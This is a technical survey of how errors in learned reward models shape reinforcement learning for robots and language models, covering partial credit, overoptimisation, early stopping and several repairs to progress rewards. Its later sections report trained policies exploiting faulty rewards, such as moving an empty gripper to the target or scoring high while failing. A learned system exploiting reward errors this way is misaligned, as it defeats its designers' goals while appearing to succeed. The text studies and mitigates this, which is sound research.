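Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use the same rate equation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* to examine which outputs gain probability during training. They conclude that some reward errors are harmless and others help.

Consider a policy that opens a drawer fully in 1% of attempts, halfway in 60%, and not at all in 39%. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, with an average of 0.31. With exact rewards, the three logits change at these rates:

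- fully open: 0.01 × (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.007
- half open: 0.60 × (0.5 − 0.31) ≈ 0.114
- closed: 0.39 × (0 − 0.31) ≈ −0.121

The logit for half-open drawers rises about 17 times as fast as the logit for fully open ones, although fully open drawers have the higher reward. An outcome's share grows only if its logit rises faster than the average of all the logits, weighted by current share. That average rises at about 0.021, so the share of fully open drawers falls.

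The robot soon opens the drawer halfway in nearly every attempt, and the average reward is close to 0.5. Half-open drawers then have almost no advantage over the average. Fully open drawers have an advantage of 0.5, but their logit rises very slowly because they are so rare. In a numerical solution of the equations, the share of fully open drawers drops from 1% to about 0.3% before it recovers.

Now suppose that the model wrongly scores half-open drawers 0. The average score is 0.01 and only fully open drawers score above it, so the share of attempts that end with a fully open drawer rises from the start. The robot reaches the point where half of its attempts fully open the drawer about ten times sooner than with the exact reward.

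The variance at the start does not predict this result, since the exact reward is slower despite having the higher variance (0.064, compared with 0.010 for the faulty reward). Shang and colleagues point out the same reversal in their theorem. The exact reward is slow because its variance collapses once the policy produces almost nothing but the middling output.

This trap does not appear in the reweighting formula for a KL penalty. The formula multiplies each outcome's share by exp(score/β), however small the share is, so the highest-scoring outcome always gains on the others. But the formula describes the policy that training would reach if it fully optimised the penalised reward, and the trap is about how long training takes to reach it.

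### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify errors by the score, by the true reward and by how often the starting policy produces the output:

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best output | Harmful: raising the score can lower the true reward |
| A bad output gets a middling score and is more likely than the best output | Harmful: training can stall near the bad output |
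| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless it is the best output |
| A very unlikely output gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A middling output gets a low score and is more likely than the best output | Can be beneficial: training avoids the trap |

A score below the starting average is usually harmless. Under exact training, the average never falls, so an output that starts below it stays below it and keeps losing probability.

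For unlikely outputs, the guarantee depends heavily on the length of training. Suppose the wrong scores are off by at most 1 and each output has its own logit. To keep the resulting policy within 1% of the policy that correct scores would produce, the theorem requires the affected outputs to have a starting probability below

0.02 / exp(10T)

where T is the training time in the units of the rate equation. This limit is about one in a million at T = 1 and one in 24 billion at T = 2. In the drawer example, even the faster run takes about 72 units. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so rare outputs may remain harmless for much longer, but it does not guarantee this over a useful length of training. Replies such as "Happy Birthday" were presumably very rare when Cheng and colleagues began training, and their language models still came to produce them.

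The main theorem, on beneficial errors, also has demanding conditions. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, it applies if the starting policy produces the middling output at least 92% of the time and the best output less than about one time in a million. The time to reach a high reward is then provably at least proportional to p to the power −14/13 with exact rewards, and at most proportional to 1/p if the middling output gets a low score, where p is the starting probability of the best output. The difference between the two times can be arbitrarily long, but the ratio of the bounds grows slowly. Making p a million times smaller raises it only about threefold. The drawer example falls outside the theorem's conditions and still has a tenfold delay, so the problem is probably worse than the proof shows.

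The analysis makes several other simplifications:

- The policy responds to a single prompt, so learning one task cannot affect another.
- The logits are linear functions of fixed features of the outputs, unlike those of a neural network.
- Training uses exact gradients and very small steps. In practice, an algorithm learns from a sample of outputs and may never see the rare ones.
- The reward applies to a complete output, not to each step.

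The main theorem also assumes that the features of different outputs don't overlap. In the drawer example, this means that practising half-openings teaches the robot nothing about full openings, which is implausible because both begin with hooking the handle and pulling. Shang and colleagues show that if the middling and best outputs have similar features, the middling one need not obstruct training. If the features are extremely similar, rewarding the middling output may even be necessary to reach the best one. If the features conflict, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best output.

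Intermediate scores are therefore more useful in a progress reward when the partial result is a step toward completing the task. Opening a drawer halfway is usually a step toward opening it fully, but a robot learns less about lifting a whole stack of books from shelving five books one at a time.

### When partial credit hurts

Shang and colleagues tested partial credit on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt set two requirements for the reply, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each requirement met, while the other gave 1 if the reply met both and 0 otherwise.

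If the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one. Training on the all-or-nothing reward could then teach it both. If it initially met both about equally often, either reward tended to work well.

However, the starting probabilities alone do not predict the outcome. In some other cases with a large initial difference, the model learned both requirements quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training began with partial credit and then switched to rewarding only fully correct outputs. When almost no outputs were fully correct at the start, this worked better than requiring full correctness throughout.

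These results help explain why partial credit benefited Hu and colleagues' agents, which rarely passed the final check. The low weight on progress should also make a trap easier to leave, but the trap remains because a common partial result can still score above the average.

### Counting only the mistakes that may do harm

Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy, which also counts a pair as correct if the worse output scores below the policy's average. For one better and one worse output, the condition is

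score of the worse < max(score of the better, average score)

Suppose the better output scores 0.2, the worse one scores 0.3, and the average score is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this ranking as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training will make both outputs less common.

They tested the measure by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less true reward than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to likely outputs did not consistently help, although the theory predicts that errors on unlikely outputs matter less.

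These correlations are much lower than those Wen and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the 13 reward models were existing ones chosen for their range of quality, so they differ in many ways besides label noise. Accuracy seems most useful for comparing versions of the same model, and much less useful for choosing between models from different developers.

The harm-aware measure can also count a pair as correct when the better output is the only fully correct one but scores below the average, even though training will suppress that output. The measure could therefore fail to detect a progress model that systematically scores successes too low.

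### What happens as optimisation continues

Accuracy at the start is also a weak predictor of how long training remains useful. The best-known evidence comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes their set-up, a "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and labels the data used to train smaller proxies. When a language model then optimises a proxy, the proxy's score almost always keeps rising, but the gold score often rises at first and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the gap between the two scores shows how far the policy exploits quirks of the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data reduce the decline.

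Random noise alone does not produce such a decline. Wen and colleagues analyse a proxy whose score is the true reward plus independent noise, where both follow normal distributions. Let q be the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. Their integral for the ranking accuracy on random pairs then simplifies to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√q)/π

If an engineer selects outputs that score one point above average, their true reward is on average q points above average. At an accuracy of 75%, q is 0.5, so half of any gain in the score is real. As the score increases, the true reward rises more slowly but never falls.

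Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments did not always fit this formula. With one reward model as the true reward, the true reward hardly fell. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The true reward falls only if the proxy's errors depend on the output, so that stronger optimisation leads towards outputs that the proxy overrates.

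Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the decline geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Described this way, the possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and the expected return is a linear function on it.

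A simpler version uses only the share x of attempts that open the right drawer and the share y that open the wrong one. Suppose no attempt opens both, so x + y cannot exceed 1. The true reward is x, and the proxy is x + 1.2y. A policy starts at x = y = 0.1 and moves in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest:

1. It increases both shares until they add up to 1, at x = 0.46 and y = 0.54. The true reward rises from 0.10 to 0.46.
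2. It can now raise the proxy only by replacing right drawers with wrong ones, until x = 0 and y = 1. The true reward falls to 0.

If the proxy were x + 0.9y, the first stage would look much the same, but in the second stage training would replace wrong drawers with right ones and the true reward would rise to 1. We can't tell from the rising success rate which of the two outcomes will happen until the shares add up to 1.

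Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small simulated environments, including grids and random decision problems with up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Most of the proxies mixed the true reward with an unrelated random one, so this figure is not an estimate of how often learned progress rewards fail. The decline was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward.

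### A rule for stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues measure that closeness by treating the two rewards as vectors, removing the parts that cannot affect any choice of policy, and taking the angle θ between what remains. The angle is zero only if the two rewards rank every pair of policies in the same order. This condition is stricter than ranking every pair of outcomes correctly, as the book example shows.

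If an engineer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy vector

Here the distance is how far the policy's action frequencies have moved. At least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall during the next step if and only if the inequality holds.

In the drawer example, the proxy vector is (1, 1.2), with a length of 1.56, and the true reward is (1, 0). The angle between them is about 50°, so the threshold is 0.77 × 1.56 = 1.2. The proxy gains 1.56 per unit of distance in the first stage, so training continues. In the second stage, it gains only 0.14, so training stops at x = 0.46, before the true reward falls.

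The rule also stops training early with the harmless proxy, x + 0.9y. The angle is 42° and the threshold is 0.9, but the second stage gains only 0.07 per unit of distance, so training stops at x = 0.52. Continuing would have raised x to 1.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every decline when it used the correct angle. On average, the rule lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. If the assumed angle is too small, the result can be as bad as training without the rule. Estimating the angle may require expensive judgements of the true reward, and estimating action frequencies is difficult for a robot that learns from camera images.

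### Properties to check besides order

Training depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, on their variance across the policy's own attempts, and on errors in scoring the outcomes the policy is likely to produce. An engineer needs to check these together, because a fault in one can make another look good.

On the drawer task, for example, Robometer's average score for successes was just above its average for wrong-object failures and far above its average for other failures. For the starting policy, the variance between these three groups was 0.043. If Robometer had correctly given wrong-object failures the same low score as other failures, the variance would have been 0.030. The false credit made the reward look more informative, so selecting a reward by variance alone would have favored the faulty scores.

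## What reduces the exploitation of a progress reward, and what does it cost?

Even the best available progress model has faults that a policy can exploit. Luo and colleagues' re-rendered reward prevented most of the harm on the drawer task, but it needs a simulator that records every object's position. Potential-based shaping, min-form credit and early stopping don't need such a simulator, but none of them corrects a high score for a failed attempt. Other repairs are meant to correct the score through the training data, the scoring formula, updates during training or separate checks of the task state. A designer can also rely less on the score.

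Lower error on recorded attempts is only weak evidence that a repair works. A stronger test is to train a policy with the repaired reward and measure its success without that reward. But if training also uses a true success signal, good results show that the learned reward is useful alongside that signal, not that it can replace it.

### Staging failures in simulation

A progress model trained only on successes has no examples of failures such as dropped objects. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) generated such examples with a program that plans a pick-and-place motion and then alters it to make it fail. Turning off collision avoidance sends the arm into an object, shifting the grasp target makes the gripper miss, and random rotations shake the object loose while the arm carries it. An altered grasp sometimes still succeeds, so the program checks the object's position and discards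 attempts that did not fail as intended. The progress label rises until the failure and then declines, but rises again if the robot recovers from a collision.

The program produced about 12,500 attempts, but only 255 include a recovery. Fang and colleagues added recordings from other sources and trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on the combined data. Its average error on test attempts was 0.081, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without failures. Both errors were measured offline, on a test set that follows the same labelling rules. On real-robot recordings alone, the full model's error was 0.259, so it is much less accurate outside simulation.

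Fang and colleagues also trained policies, always with a true completion signal. In simulation, they added the progress score after every five actions, scaled so that the scores in a full-length attempt add up to at most 1. Completing the task adds another 1, so, before discounting, a failed attempt can't earn more than a successful one. Success rates matched or exceeded those from the completion signal alone. On a real arm, adding the score raised successes from 6 to 8 out of 10 at stacking cups and from 4 to 7 out of 10 at putting a ball in a basket. With so few trials, either difference could be due to chance.

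None of these policies trained on the version without failures, so the experiments do not show whether synthetic failures reduce exploitation. The program also does not produce failures involving the wrong object or the wrong destination, two common sources of false credit. The main drawback of synthetic failures is that a program can produce only the ones a designer has thought of.

### Labelling retries

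The retries in human demonstrations can also serve as training data, and *Beyond Monotonic Progress* uses them in a method called ReTVL. An annotator marks only the moment at which each correction starts, which is easier to identify than the start of the mistake or the end of the recovery. Training then compares pairs of moments. The score should be higher before the mistake than around the mark, and it should be higher again after the correction. For a pair with scores V₊ (the one that should be higher) and V₋, the loss is

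−w × ln σ((V₊ − V₋)/T)

where σ is the logistic function, T sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap, and the weight w shrinks with distance from the mark. The loss falls as V₊ rises above V₋. Ordinary time labels still set the scale for frames away from the retries.

With 30 annotated recordings per task, ReTVL scored the moments before a mistake above the retry in 74% of comparisons. A model trained on the number of steps left until success did so in 30%. Robometer, which had no task-specific training, did so in only 9%, despite having the highest VOC (0.994). Lowering the progress labels by hand around each retry, instead of comparing pairs, reduced ReTVL's figure from 74% to 49%.

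The policies trained on these scores learned by imitation. Each short stretch of a demonstration got a weight between 0 and 1 according to how much the score rose during it:

weight = (rise − (average rise − 2 SD)) / (4 SD), limited to between 0 and 1

where SD is the standard deviation of the rises. A stretch with an average rise has a weight of 0.5. On four real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, the average success rate was 41% with equal weights, 63% with weights from the steps-to-success model and 80% with ReTVL. ReTVL gave stretches that annotators had identified as mistakes an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the steps-to-success model.

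The success rates are independent of the score, so they are good evidence that better scores make better filters. They provide little evidence about exploitation, because a policy that imitates a fixed set of recordings does not search for behaviour with a higher score. The method also assumes that a correction works. If a person's second attempt also fails, the pairs wrongly train the score to rise after that attempt starts.

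### Comparing the motion with a prediction

A different kind of repair rewards the latest motion instead of the state that the robot has reached. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, trained a network on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change over the next half second. A separate, fixed network turns each image into a list of numbers, so a change in the scene is a vector. Let v be the predicted change and u the change that actually happens. With the settings in the paper, the score is

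direction = cosine of the angle between u and v

size = the shorter of the two lengths divided by the longer

score = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

limited to between −1 and 1. For example:

| Motion | Direction | Size | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right direction, half as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| No motion | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Opposite direction, same distance | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |

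A robot that holds a drawer half open therefore gets a negative score at each step, however advanced the scene looks. But the formula doesn't rule out undoing and redoing work. The network scores four overlapping half-second windows per second. A sudden drop falls within about two of them and costs at most 2 points, while picking the object up again over five seconds is worth up to 20. (Zhang and colleagues shift and rescale the scores before training, which changes these amounts but doesn't make them cancel.)

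The most direct test of exploitation uses two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies trained from scratch on the learned reward alone, and the simulator's success signal was used only to evaluate them. Policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded nearly every time on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine, the progress model by Tan and colleagues, solved neither. Zhang and colleagues also compared each saved policy's average learned reward, rescaled to 0–1, with its success rate. Over the last quarter of training on the microwave task, the two differed by 0.001 with Dream2Reward and by 0.222 with Robo-Dopamine. The fifth of policies with the highest learned reward had an average success rate of 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine.

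These results clearly show exploitation of the Robo-Dopamine reward, but its scores may not be the cause. At every step, the policies received the whole progress score as a reward, shifted and rescaled by fixed amounts. Even a perfect score can reward stalling when used this way, and Tan and colleagues had used potential-based shaping to avoid that. The two rewards in the experiment therefore differ in both the score and how it was converted. Zhang and colleagues did not run Robometer in the same set-up.

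The offline comparison has a different weakness. On 400 real-robot attempts, the AUROC was 0.95 for Dream2Reward and 0.93 for Robometer. However, 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a policy. A score that recognised human control perfectly and otherwise guessed would have an AUROC of

(200/234) × 1 + (34/234) × 0.5 = 0.93

so neither result proves that the score detects failure. On four real tasks, policies improved from fixed recordings succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer and 17% with no learned reward. The gain over no learned reward is clear, but the gap between the two models could be chance.

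### Withholding reward when confidence is low

A progress model can also withhold the reward when its progress estimate is uncertain. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the robot's last few frames with every short clip of a single successful demonstration, and uses the position of the best match as the progress estimate. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the match is good enough and the estimate is higher than any earlier one in the attempt.

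Some clips score higher than others against almost anything, so each clip has its own threshold. The threshold is the clip's best score against the demonstration itself, minus 0.5. If that best score is 3.0, for instance, the robot's frames have to score at least 2.5 against the clip.

As with Yong and colleagues' running-maximum reward, the robot earns nothing by repeating work. The fixed reward of 1 also limits how much the robot can earn from one mistake. Suppose the demonstration has 50 clips and a false match takes the robot from clip 5 to clip 45. The robot earns 1 for the jump and loses the 39 rewards for the clips in between. Under the running-maximum reward, it would earn 0.8 of the total available for the same jump.

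In an offline comparison, Yang and colleagues examined the rewards for one failed and one successful attempt at folding a shirt. RARM gave the failed attempt half as much reward as the successful one, Robometer gave it 88% as much, and RARM without its confidence threshold gave it almost twice as much. Policies trained on two simulated tasks succeeded less often without the threshold, but also less often with a very strict one, which withheld too much correct reward. The training reward included 5 for true success, so these runs test the learned score only as an addition to a reliable signal.

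Yang and colleagues trained policies on a real robot for 90 attempts per task, then tested each policy in 30 trials. The table gives the number of successes.

| Task | Before training | Success reward only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

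RARM's lead on the last two tasks is large. Robometer did worse than the success reward at passing an object, so a dense reward can be worse than a rare but correct one. The table does not show how much of RARM's advantage comes from the confidence threshold, because RARM also uses a demonstration of the exact task and turns scores into rewards differently.

The threshold can't distinguish a wrong action from a correct one that looks unfamiliar. A robot that solves the task by a different route may get no progress reward at all, and Yang and colleagues leave coverage of different strategies to future work. Repetitive tasks are also difficult, because similar images occur at different stages. To test recovery, Yang and colleagues pushed the simulated arm 20 cm off course during an attempt. Success rates fell by about half, from 95.6% to 48.2% for RARM and from 48.8% to 23.7% for Robometer.

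### Marking down the policy's own images

The methods above freeze the progress model before policy training starts. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps updating it, so that it can correct scores for behaviour that appears only during training. The model compares the current image with the first image and an image of the goal, and estimates progress, with a measure of uncertainty. The reward is the estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty.

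One method keeps updating the reward model during policy training. For expert demonstrations, the target is still the time label. For the policy's own recent attempts, the target is 0.9 times the model's current estimate, an adjustment called push-back. Seven full push-back updates would cut a false score by about half, and nobody has to identify the failure first.

Push-back also lowers correct scores, because it applies to every image from the policy. Suppose a goal image appears in both kinds of data. Let v be its time label, μ the model's score, and w the weight of the policy's images relative to the demonstrations. If the loss is a squared error, which is what the paper's loss reduces to when the uncertainty is fixed, the score settles where the two pulls balance:

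(μ − v) + w × 0.1μ = 0, so μ = v / (1 + 0.1w)

With equal weights, the score is 91% of the label. If the policy's images have ten times the weight, it is 50%. A success that looks unlike any demonstration has no label to prevent its score from falling towards zero, as the score of a false success would.

Ayalew and colleagues tested push-back on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. They trained the policies without the true reward and evaluated them using the simulator's own reward and success rate. Push-back helped on several tasks, most clearly at opening a door and hammering. On the simplest task, reaching a position, the policy succeeded early but its true return then declined, and the decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suggest that push-back penalised near-expert behaviour too heavily.

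The formula shows how this could happen. A robot that reaches the goal early and stays there fills its recent data with goal images. If w is 10 for those images and 1 for images at 80% progress, the goal images settle at a score of 0.50 and the others at 0.73, so the robot would earn more by moving away from the goal. A designer could reduce push-back as the policy improves, but would need to know that it has improved. Ayalew and colleagues did not use push-back in their real-robot experiments, which trained policies on fixed recordings.

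### Checking each stage

A separate check can confirm a specific condition before the score rises any further. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model to divide 30 demonstrations of each task into K stages, and then train smaller networks to recognise the stage and the progress within it. If the robot is in stage k, counting from 0, and has progress p within that stage, the reward at each step is

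(k + p) / K

and 1 if the task succeeds. For tasks that involve grasping, another network has to confirm a stable grasp before k can move past the grasping stage. If the images look too unlike the demonstrations, k returns to 0.

Suppose a task has four stages: approach, grasp, move and place. Without a grasp check, a robot that moves an empty gripper to the target could reach the third stage and earn between 0.50 and 0.75 per step. With the check, it stays in the second stage and earns at most 0.50.

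Yang and colleagues report that policies trained without the check on two simulated tasks exploited its absence. The reward advanced before the robot had a secure grasp, and the robot often moved to the target with an empty gripper or dropped the object on the way. This is direct evidence that a check can prevent a particular exploit, although they do not count how often each behaviour occurred. All of their runs included the true success signal in the reward. For the real robot, they only compared reward curves on recorded videos, so there is no evidence yet from training a policy on a real robot.

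Even with the check, policies trained on the staged reward succeeded in 63% of attempts at a simulated task that involves picking up a cube. Policies trained on a hand-written reward succeeded in 96% of attempts, and those trained on a success signal alone succeeded in 1%. The staged reward did as well as the hand-written one at pulling and pushing a cube.

Each check covers one condition, and a designer has to know which conditions matter. A grasp check, for example, wouldn't detect a robot that carries the wrong object securely. The check is a learned network, so a policy could learn to produce images that pass it without a real grasp. The method suits tasks whose stages always come in the same order. The robot receives the whole score at every step, so if success ended the attempt, it could earn more reward by waiting near the end of the last stage than by finishing.

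### Using the score only at the start

Yong and colleagues used their vision-language model's scores only to initialise the value function, during the first 0.4% of training. The reward for completing the task can then correct any false credit, whereas the errors in a score that remains in the reward recur throughout training.

As with potential-based shaping, this protection depends on a reliable completion reward and on the policy completing the task often enough to learn from it. If the task is so hard that the robot never finishes it early in training, the initial estimate may fade before it helps, and no progress score remains to replace it.

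### Matching the use to the accuracy of the score

How accurate a progress score must be depends on how strongly its use favours high scores. Suppose 0.1% of a policy's attempts are failures that the model wrongly scores 1, and all other attempts score 0. The table shows how common these failures become under different uses of the score. For imitation, it shows their share of the weighted training data.

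| Use of the score | Share of false-credit failures |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.1% |
| Imitation with weights from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Keeping the top 10% of attempts | 1% |
| Choosing the best of 10 attempts | 1% |
| Choosing the best of 100 attempts | 9.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty with β = 1 | 0.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | up to 100% |

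Weighting and filtering can increase the share of failures only by a limited factor, here two or ten. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 allows a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before the shares are rescaled to add up to 1. A rare fault that is harmless in a filter can therefore be ruinous in a reward. A KL penalty can limit how far a policy moves towards overrated behaviour, but it cannot raise the probability of a success relative to that of a failure with the same score.

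The uses also require different kinds of accuracy. Filtering requires only that the final scores be in roughly the right order, whereas choosing between actions requires the score to detect small differences between similar states. Shaping is useful only if most changes in the score have the right sign, but with potential-based shaping and a true completion reward, errors mainly slow learning. The requirement is strictest when the score is the only reward, because it must not overrate any behaviour that the policy can learn.

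Filtering also lets a person watch the selected attempts before the policy is trained on them. In online reinforcement learning, a failure that the reward wrongly credits as progress can become common before anyone has labelled an example of it.

Filtering is safer only if the designer does not repeat it too often. Suppose the designer keeps the top 10% of attempts, trains the policy to imitate them, collects new attempts and filters again with the same reward model. If the policy reproduces the mix of attempts it was trained on, failures that receive false credit can grow from 0.1% of attempts to 1%, 10% and then 100% in three rounds. To catch this growth early enough, people would have to label a sample of the selected attempts in every round.
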